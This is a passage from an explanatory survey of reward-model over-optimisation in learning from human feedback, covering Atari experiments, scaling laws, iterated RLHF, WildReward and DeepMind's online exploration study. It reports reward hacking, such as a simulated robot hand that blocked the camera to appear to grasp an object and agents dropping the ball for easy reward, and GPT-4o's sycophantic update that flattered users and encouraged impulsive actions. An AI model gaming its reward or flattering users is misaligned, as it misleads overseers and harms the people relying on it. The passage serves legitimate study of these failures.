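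This may be because, in the long runs, most labelled clips showed an agent that already ran well, and few showed the transition from bad running to good, which every new agent has to go through. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they did not find a significant effect of this kind in their simplest environments. In one of those, a pair of rooms joined by a doorway, they traced the failures to places the first agent had rarely visited. A single reward model scored some of these places far too high. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first.

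McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward function works only for the agent trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy and not really a reward function. That seems to describe the three failures in Atari correctly. Online feedback had corrected the reward model errors that one agent encountered while learning to play well, but a different agent could encounter others.

Replacing the agent sometimes works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested rewards that its method had repaired with feedback, in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New agents trained on these rewards reached near-optimal performance in all three, but in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for substantially longer than the agent used during the repair. The paper recommends training both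 agents for the same number of steps, which again ties the reward model to the conditions in which it learned.

### Where learned and true reward agreed

Ibarz and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the game score directly. They summed each over stretches of 25 or 1,000 steps of play and plotted one total against the other. With a perfect reward model, all the points would lie on a straight line. Leike and colleagues, who reproduced the 1,000-step plots, describe the reward models for Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert as well aligned, and those for Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge as poorly aligned.

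Part of the explanation is that points are rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. Many pairs of clips contain no points, so the annotator records a tie and the reward model learns little. Comparisons also don't record the size of a reward. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 in the same way as to one worth 100, and the reward model can learn the difference only if other pairs link the 11-point and 100-point clips.

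Human labels caused much of the remaining mismatch between the learned reward and the game score. Rewards learned from synthetic labels generally matched the score well, but those learned from human labels did not in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge the annotator penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Annotators also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge but little in most games. In Pong and Breakout the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit when play restarted.

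Hero is the most instructive case because its learned reward agreed well with the score, yet the new agent's performance still collapsed in the frozen test. The plots cover play by the agent that trained with the reward model, so they could not show loopholes that only another agent would find. Ibarz and colleagues also point to the timing of rewards. The learned reward was less accurate over 25 steps than over 1,000, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For instance, if the reward model gives a reward as the agent approaches a prize, the agent might approach it repeatedly without ever taking it.

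### How new labels repair an error

In those three games, agents trained online avoided a lasting collapse because their behaviour affected which clips were labelled, and the labels in turn updated the reward model. If the reward model overrates some useless behaviour, reinforcement learning makes that behaviour more frequent, so it starts to appear in the clips chosen for labelling. The annotator sees it next to a clip of ordinary play and prefers the ordinary play. Training on this label lowers the useless behaviour's score, and the agent moves away from it in the next round. Ibarz and colleagues liken this to adversarial training, with the agent in effect searching for the reward model's weaknesses.

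How long the repair takes depends on the rate of labelling. The schedule in the 2018 experiments gives roughly 50 comparisons per round early in training and five near the end. Five comparisons involve ten clips, so a behaviour that appears in 1% of clips has about a 10% chance of being among them, and one that appears in 20% of clips has about a 90% chance. An exploit could therefore grow for some time before any label counted against it. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in game score during online training while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that online feedback is effective in preventing it in Atari games.

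That conclusion depends on an annotator who recognises the error. The frozen test provides little evidence about human annotators, because its reward models came from the best of several runs, and only the experiments with synthetic labels had several runs per game. Unlike a program that reads the score, a person can mistake a failure for a success. *OpenAI's Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the first set of experiments, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More labels from the same view would have reinforced this behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

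Short clips can hide an error too. Both teams told annotators to judge only what they could see in the clip, and less than two seconds of a Pong volley looks like competent play whether or not the volley ever ends. Annotators would probably rate two such clips as a tie. Unless some clip shows the agent winning a point, the reward model can't learn from the labels that winning one is better. Updating the reward model also can't help when the problem is the annotator's preferences, as with the dropped balls in Pong and Breakout. Those reward models received human labels throughout training, and each new batch reinforced the same misplaced priority.

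Annotators can also label an error only after it occurs, and in these experiments they did not watch the agent live. In the 2018 runs with human feedback, they labelled clips about every six hours. In that time the agent took 1.2 million steps, or about 22 hours of play at normal speed, while the reward model received no new labels. The delay wasted only computing time, because a game can be restarted.

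## Language models: retraining the reward model in rounds

In the Atari experiments, labels arrived throughout training and the reward model changed with them. Developers of language models have mostly worked in a few large rounds. They train a policy against a frozen reward model, collect comparisons between the new policy's answers, train a new reward model and begin again. The policy can over-optimise within each round, so it matters how much one set of labels can improve it.

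### How far one set of labels goes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90% of the pairs, optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

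They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Both ways, true reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

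$R$ is the gain in true reward, $a$ reflects how fast it rises at first, and $b$ reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 and returns to zero at 148. Lowering $b$ to 0.3 moves the peak to a divergence of 106 and raises it to 3.1.

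Larger reward models had this effect. In reinforcement learning, $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while $a$ hardly changed. More labels also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without raising the peak, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

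The same curve appears in DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The formula had half the error of a simpler quadratic fit.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the highest true reward a policy can reach grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in comparisons adds a little less reward than the one before. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter annotator and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the rule explained at least 97% of the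 variation, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model. In their theory, the KL divergence that a policy can usefully reach also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

These results concern a single set of labels, but Gao and colleagues also calculated what rounds might achieve. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

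$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high, so four rounds would allow four times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and did not test its assumptions. They attribute most of the $b$ term to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which new labels can address. Retraining in rounds does not reduce the losses that the $a$ term captures, such as those from ordinary noise in the reward model's scores.

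### Weekly updates at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues were already working in rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how they updated the reward model and policy of a 52-billion-parameter assistant about once a week with new comparisons from crowdworkers. Their reward models had become less reliable at higher scores, probably because the training data contained few answers that good. A policy trained to score highly writes such answers, so comparing them supplies the missing data. In each round, Bai and colleagues mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy.

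The assistant from these rounds was clearly better than an earlier one, but it had also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used the same number, split equally between the original dataset, best-of-n sampling and policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so a larger dataset can't explain the improvement. But the experiment covered only helpfulness, and it didn't separate the effect of the policies' own answers from that of best-of-n sampling.

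The rounds also did not close the gap between the reward models' predictions and crowdworkers' ratings of the policies. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing the method with open models, credits both Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 with showing that rounds improve a model significantly. It also notes that outsiders do not have full access to either project's data and training details.

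### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is a systematic study of how retraining the reward model in rounds affects over-optimisation. It used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human annotator.

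In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the annotator model labelled them. The researchers trained a reward model, then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning against it. They ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. The KL penalty did little to restrain the policy, because its coefficient was 0.0001 and a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points.

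They varied three choices that a developer has to make in every round:

| Choice | Options compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback data | newest round only; all rounds together; an equal share from each round, with the total held constant | all rounds together did best |
| Reward | newest reward model; mean score of all rounds' models; lowest score from any of them; one model with averaged weights | little difference with small reward models |
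| Starting policy | base model; previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies | base model was the most reliable |

The base model here is the policy after it has learned to imitate written answers but before any reward training.

When every policy restarted from the base model, pooling the data gave consistently higher true reward, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Beyond about 200, the true reward of first-round policies collapsed to below zero, while that of fourth-round policies stayed above zero whichever data they used. Sampling from all rounds was slightly better than using the newest round alone, and preventing repeated instructions in the sample made only a modest difference. With pooling, the reward model takes longer to train in each round.

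The version with only the newest data is the best evidence that fresh answers matter. Its fourth reward model had no more comparisons than its first, but the policy trained on it did not collapse, although this configuration had only four random seeds. The main change was that a trained policy had written the answers. Pooling data across rounds adds quantity as well as freshness, and quantity may have mattered a lot. The first round's 1,000 comparisons are below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found, although they used different models.

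Combining successive reward models worked less well than pooling the data. At 70 million parameters, averaging either their scores or their weights worked about as well as using only the newest model. At 160 million parameters, using the mean or the lowest of their scores came close to pooling by the fourth round, but both methods require running every reward model during reinforcement learning, which adds time and memory.

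### Why over-optimisation shrinks and the gains diminish

As in Atari, over-optimisation shrinks because new labels cover the answers that exploited the previous reward model, but here the correction comes much less often. Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between the learned and true rewards narrowed from round to round. Within a round, however, the policy can still move beyond the answers in the data. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores rather than just the averages, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round, and fastest in the first.

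For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds. One reason is that a better reward model has fewer errors left to correct. Another is that, with pooling, each round adds proportionally less data. The second round doubles the number of comparisons, but the fourth adds only a third. If Aouad and colleagues' rule applied here, the second round would deliver about half of the total improvement between the first and fourth rounds, the third 29% and the fourth 20%. This is only an illustration, because they studied comparisons collected in advance and left adaptive collection to future work.

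Good answers are also harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the original data, 70% on answers from best-of-n sampling and 67% on answers from the later policies. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the answers had improved, but it also suggests that later rounds give less reliable guidance on each pair.

Wolf and colleagues' results are not a fair test of the prediction that four rounds would bring four times the gain, even though they appear to fall short of it. The formula describes a policy that continues each round from where it stopped and never goes past the peak. In Wolf and colleagues' best design, every policy restarts from the base model, so the distances do not accumulate across rounds. The policies that did continue had already gone past the peak in the first round.

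### Why an over-optimised policy may not recover

Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They over-optimised in the first and second rounds, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Poor labels cannot be the whole explanation, because policies that restarted from the base model improved in every round with the same annotator and the same method of sampling data.

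Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy: long training had narrowed the range of answers the policy would write. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy tries. The invented email assistant is an extreme case. If it trained at $\beta = 0.1$ against the mistaken score for leaking files, all but about one in 1.2 million of its messages would leak a file. Even if new labels then corrected the reward model, nearly every sample would be a leak with the same low score, and training would have nothing better to reinforce. The base model writes useful replies 40% of the time, so it could learn from the corrected scores at once. In the terms of the 2018 plan, the trained policy's failure to improve under a corrected reward model would be a reward-result gap.

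A narrow policy also produces less informative comparisons, because its two answers to a prompt are often alike. Bai and colleagues worried about this and partly addressed it by collecting answers from several saved versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

Policies that started from the blended starting point improved steadily on average, and the larger reward model helped them considerably, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. Restarting from the base model avoids this problem but discards what earlier policies learned. Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending might catch up with restarting after more rounds, and they stress early stopping for developers who don't restart.

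How much of this carries over to much larger models is uncertain. Wolf and colleagues justified their small policy partly by Gao and colleagues' finding that a 6-billion-parameter policy over-optimised no sooner than one with 1.2 billion. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they warn that their curves may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

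### New feedback of the wrong kind

In these simulations, the annotator's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real labels can differ from what people want. As with the human labels in Pong and Breakout, more rounds will not correct that difference.

Anthropic had seen a mild form of the problem. Many of its early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed slight displeasure. Crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful answers had been told to pick the more harmful of two, so their labels showed the model what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply would look like. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer rather than the more harmful one.

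A more public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes, including updates to memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI published no experiment separating their effects,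 so it is unknown how much of the flattery the button signal caused.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem in several ways:

- The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In trials with a small number of users, the results suggested that people liked the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so they were a poor check on a reward built from those buttons.
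- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

The release finished on 25 April. By 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Feedback from ChatGPT users helped reveal the failure quickly, but only after the update had reached them.

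OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to introduce a trial phase for volunteers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first post about the withdrawal, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback and the company was changing how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change could help when users like flattery at first but are disappointed later, though it would do less for users who remain happy with bad advice.

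### Learning rewards from ordinary conversations

Users also give feedback in their next message, for example by pointing out an error or repeating a request. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on such reactions in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

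Peng and colleagues had a language model sort users' reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and told it to choose the neutral middle level unless the evidence was strong. To find hidden approval among the neutral cases, they counted a neutral reaction as positive if the user had praised an answer within two turns of a message on a similar topic. This added about 12,000 examples. Discarding the remaining neutral cases left 186,000 examples. They checked 100 of these by hand and found little noise.

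The resulting reward model, WildReward, predicts one of four levels instead of choosing between two answers. It estimates the probabilities that the right level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a fixed scale, so it can be compared across prompts.

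Correcting 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset, greatly changed how WildReward judged refusals. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model trained on those complaints learns to penalise refusals. Peng and colleagues had the language model find such cases and correct their labels. On test questions where the model should refuse, the correction raised the 4-billion-parameter WildReward's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, because the correction also made it favour refusing some of them.

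WildReward's results are mixed but respectable for a model trained without labelled comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional model. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style and pick the correct answer, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. Reward models also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

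These results don't show whether WildReward would favour flattery. The method corrects users' unjustified complaints about refusals, but no step checks whether an answer deserved praise, so unjustified approval stays in the data. Peng and colleagues also count a relevant follow-up question as a sign of approval, although an agreeable but misleading answer can keep a conversation going too. OpenAI's account suggests that unjustified approval can do real damage.

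Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. When they built the comparisons from answers sampled before training, the model's average over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When they sampled new answers from the current policy throughout training, the average reached 62.6. The second version also used eight answers per prompt instead of four, so new answers may not explain the whole difference. WildReward stayed frozen in both versions. They left for future work a reward model that keeps learning from new conversations.

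## Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment: updating after every batch and choosing what to ask

Retraining in rounds takes more computation as the rounds get shorter, because every round trains a reward model and a policy from scratch. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that instead adjusted both models slightly after every 64 comparisons. The experiment also used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting policy did as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance.

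The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. It had been trained to imitate written answers but had not yet had any reward training. The researchers took 200,000 training prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, summarising, mathematics and science, and used each prompt for one comparison between two answers. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

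A simulated annotator made all the choices in place of people. It was a reward model trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the policy. It scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into a probability, and drew its choice at random with that probability, so it sometimes picked the answer with the lower score. Asghari and colleagues wanted this difference in size because human choices may also be more complex than the models that learn from them.

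To measure progress, the researchers had the trained policy and the starting policy answer the evaluation prompts, and the simulator computed its probability of choosing the trained policy's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means no improvement.

### Four ways to spend the same choices

| Procedure | Source of the answers compared | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
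| Offline | starting policy | trained once on all choices, then frozen | trained once against the frozen reward model |
| Periodic | latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | retrained every 400 batches on all choices so far | retrained from the starting policy each time |
| Online | current policy, two answers picked at random | adjusted after every batch | adjusted after every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | current policy, the pair with the most uncertain outcome | as in online, plus an ensemble | as in online |

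Like the best design in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, the periodic procedure pools the data and restarts the policy each round. A round takes 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, so the full set of prompts allows about eight rounds.

Unlike DPO, the offline procedure has its policy write new answers during training, which the frozen reward model compares. The researchers saved this policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on the tuning prompts. This protected the offline policy from over-optimisation because the win rate came from the simulator, which serves as the true reward in this experiment. Outside the experiment, a developer would have to collect more human judgements to do the same.

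All four procedures update the policy in a similar way. For a pair of answers $y$ and $y'$, the reward model predicts the probability that $y$ wins, and the update changes the probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the reward model gives $y$ an 80% chance of being preferred to $y'$, the signal is 0.3 and $y$ becomes more likely. The policy also trains on the same pair in reverse order, where the signal is −0.3 and $y'$ becomes less likely. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions instead of a fixed reference policy. This makes the policy change more slowly, but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move from its starting point.

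In the online procedure, the policy writes sixteen answers to each of the 64 prompts in a batch. The simulator compares two of the sixteen, picked at random, and the reward model learns from its choices. The policy then trains on the compared pair and on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers. Next, it writes sixteen answers to each of another 64 prompts and trains on the two that the reward model rates best and the two it rates worst, without new choices from the simulator. Each batch of 64 choices therefore takes 2,048 answers, and 20,000 choices take about 640,000. The procedure needs fewer labels partly because it uses more computation, which the comparison by number of choices leaves out.

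### Picking the most informative pair

Two answers picked at random may say almost the same thing, so the choice between them gives the reward model little information. Information-directed exploration addresses this with an ensemble of 100 reward models that share one large network and differ only in the small networks on top of it. Each member combines a small network with fixed random weights and another trained on the choices. Where the choices have made clear which answer is better, the trained networks compensate for the random ones and the members make similar predictions. Elsewhere, the random networks keep the predictions different. According to Asghari and colleagues, the ensemble adds well under 5% to the parameter count.

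Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that one answer will win, and the algorithm sends the simulator the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. The variance separates disagreement among the members from uncertainty about the outcome. If all 100 members predict 50%, the outcome is uncertain but the variance is zero, because the members agree that the answers are about equally good. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and a choice would show which half is closer to the truth. Measuring disagreement in probabilities rather than scores also avoids asking about pairs whose winner the members already agree on. If one member puts an answer five points ahead and another puts it eight points ahead, both predict that it will win more than 99% of the time.

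One prompt in the paper asks whether the sentiment of a comment about getting water from lettuce, cucumbers and berries is positive or negative. Among the sixteen answers, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the second two bears on which answer is right, whereas the first two could only reveal a preference about wording. The researchers produced this example before the ensemble had learned from any choices, so its disagreement could only reflect how differently the underlying language model represents the two answers. As choices come in, the ensemble should also stop selecting pairs whose differences it has already learned to judge.

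Choosing what to ask is an old idea with a mixed record. It helped little in the Atari experiments and not at all in Ye and Benton's 2026 study of expert comments, described in a later section. With language models, however, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that choosing queries well greatly reduced the number needed. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, randomly picks two reward functions from those that are plausible under the ensemble and compares the answers they score highest. It therefore asks mostly about answers that might be the best, while the 2026 rule picks the most uncertain comparison even if both answers are poor. The 2024 experiments improved only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

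### A small constant that prevents a collapse

Earlier online algorithms of this kind improved for a number of batches and then got much worse. One can go back to a policy saved before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but both remedies cost performance in the DeepMind experiments. The researchers instead added a small positive constant, $\epsilon$, to every learning signal:

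$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

They call this an affirmative nudge. With an invented value of 0.05, the two signals in the earlier example change from 0.3 and −0.3 to 0.35 and −0.25. Training now pushes the probability of the better answer up more strongly than it pushes the probability of the worse one down, and the collapse no longer occurs.

Asghari and colleagues show that adding a constant to every signal, the nudge, helps, but they do not explain why. One possible explanation is that lowering an answer's probability raises the probability of other text, and the update does not control which text. If the policy sampled freely, the nudge would cancel out on average. But the answers being compared are sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each step, so on average the nudge moves probability towards those tokens and away from all others, which could keep the policy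 from drifting into nonsense. If so, the cause of failure here differs from the one Wolf and colleagues proposed for their failing policies, which had too little variety rather than too much.

The reward model was also essential. When the researchers updated the policy directly from the choices, without a separate reward model, the best version they found did somewhat better than offline training but fell well short of the online procedure.

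### Tenfold in the simulator, a thousandfold on paper

All three alternatives did much better than offline training with the same number of choices, and information-directed exploration did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices, or about 313 batches, to match the offline policy trained on 200,000. The periodic procedure would still have been in its first round at that point.

The tenfold gain comes from the whole design, not only from fresh labels or well-chosen queries. The offline policy trained on random pairs of answers, while the online policies also trained on the best and worst of sixteen answers and received the nudge. Asghari and colleagues adjusted the design and settings of each procedure by trial and error until it worked well. This makes the comparison of the four methods fair, but it doesn't measure how much each component contributed. The clearest comparison is between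 the two online procedures, which differ mainly in how they choose queries. Their reward models also have different top layers, although the researchers found that the larger layers did not help the other procedures.

The paper's larger claim is that a million choices would give a thousandfold gain, matching offline training on a billion. This figure is a projection from a curve that the researchers fitted to the win rates of each procedure:

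$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ choices, $a$ is the number of choices at which the formula gives 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices $m$ that would match $n$ choices with exploration:

$$m = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{exp}}}\right)^{b_{\text{exp}}/b_{\text{off}}}$$

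The gain $m/n$ therefore grows without limit if $b$ is larger for exploration than for offline training. For the gain to rise from ten at 20,000 choices to a thousand at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration. If it were 1.8 times as large, the gain would rise from ten to only about 230.

The training set allowed at most 200,000 choices, so the projection extends the exploration curve at least five times beyond the data and the offline curve 5,000 times. It also assumes that both policies would eventually win every comparison, but a 9-billion-parameter model might stop improving well before then. If the offline policy levelled off first, no number of offline choices would match exploration, so the ratio would be meaningless. The newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also describes the efficiency gain as solid within the simulator but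 advises caution about the thousandfold figure.

### What real annotators and rare harms would add

The same simulator made the training choices and judged the final answers, so a policy that learned to score higher with answers people dislike would have counted as an improvement. The simulator's choices also follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward models assume, but people's choices do not. A method that learns an annotator's preferences ten times faster might also learn the annotator's mistakes faster. Slower learning already picked up such mistakes in the case of the dropped balls in Pong.

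Human annotators would also have to keep up with training, because they must label each batch before the policy can generate the next one. If annotators returned labels every six hours, as in the 2018 Atari runs, 313 batches would take 78 days. A company with many annotators on call could work much faster, but it would have to organise the labelling around the training run.

The experiment did not test whether the method finds rare harms, but a rough calculation suggests that it could help, within limits. In each batch, the policy generates 1,024 candidate answers, and 128 of them go to the simulator. If the invented email assistant leaked a file once in a thousand answers, there would be a leak among the candidates in 64% of batches, but among 128 answers picked at random in only 12%. Choosing by uncertainty could bring more of these leaks to an annotator, and because the candidates are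 only drafts, no file has to be sent. However, this depends on the ensemble members disagreeing about the leak. If they all confidently overrate it, uncertainty would not lead the algorithm to select it, and reward models that share one large network may well make the same mistake. A leak that occurred once in a million answers would have only a 27% chance of appearing among all the candidates generated over 20,000 comparisons.

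Asghari and colleagues also chose queries only among answers to a given prompt. They took the prompts in random order, so the algorithm could not favour prompts on subjects where the reward model was unsure. They list selecting prompts, handling longer conversations and training agents whose actions have delayed consequences as future work. They also list having an AI system help the annotator, for example by proposing a reason why one answer is better, which a person would then check.

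Other researchers would find the result hard to check. The paper states that it is not intended to give enough detail to reproduce the result, the prompts come from an internal collection, and the text gives no value for the nudge.

### The dispute over fresh answers

In an earlier study at the same company, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use "online" for essentially what the DeepMind experiment calls offline training. Their offline policies learn only from stored answers. They asked whether new answers help without new labels, which isn't obvious because the online and offline policies ultimately depend on the same comparisons.

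Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge and trained 770-million-parameter policies on four public datasets. Online and offline training used the same loss function and differed only in the source of the answers. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, online training generally did better, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on every dataset. The advantage was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline policies is unlikely to explain the gap.

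In their most informative test, the researchers checked whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair of answers from an online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on them in the original order repeats the online run. In random order, the same answers and labels produced a policy that did little better than ordinary offline training, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. Mild shuffling did no harm. A wide range of answers was therefore not enough, and it also mattered that each answer arrived at about the stage of training when the policy would have written it.

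Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy barely improved the new policy over its starting point, even though the online policy was much stronger. It worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy. Online policies wrote better answers than offline ones but were worse at telling good stored answers from bad ones, with accuracy below 50% compared with 60% to 70%. Offline training made even the preferred answers less likely, though the likelihood of rejected answers fell more.

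These results depend on the training method. When Tang and colleagues had the policy imitate the better answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled data also came closer to online performance on two of three datasets, while ordinary offline data caught up more slowly. Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that training on the policy's own answers is fundamentally necessary, and it comes from models that are small by current standards. They also acknowledge that offline training on a regularly updated dataset is effectively online.

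Sun and colleagues' finding that Zephyr at first gained more from outside answers seems to contradict this, but their models started further from those answers and had more to learn from them. Tang and colleagues had first trained their starting policy to imitate the stored answers, which therefore already resembled its own. To separate variety from quality, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the ordinary outside set. These raised its win rate by 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 12.7 for the ordinary set. In the second round, after training on the ordinary set, Zephyr gained 8.6 points from Llama-3's answers, 3.0 from more of the ordinary set and 12.5 from its own answers.

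Sun and colleagues propose a simple test for deciding which data to use. A preference model compares the policy's own answers with outside answers, and the developer trains on whichever set wins more often. The test selected the more effective data in eight of nine cases, covering three models at three stages of training, but this overstates its reliability. Three of the nine cases involve Phi-2, a small model whose win rate never rose above 7%, so the differences there are small. With another training method, the test selected Llama-3's own answers after a first round of training on outside data, and training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

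### Getting part of the benefit without new answers

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that the debate has overlooked the reward model, which online methods usually have and DPO lacks. A reward model has no information beyond the comparisons it is trained on, but they find that it learns the preferences more accurately than a DPO policy does. It reduces each answer to a single number, whereas DPO derives its score from the probabilities of every token, which leaves more room to fit noise. When they flipped labels at random, DPO could memorise the resulting labels, but the reward model could not.

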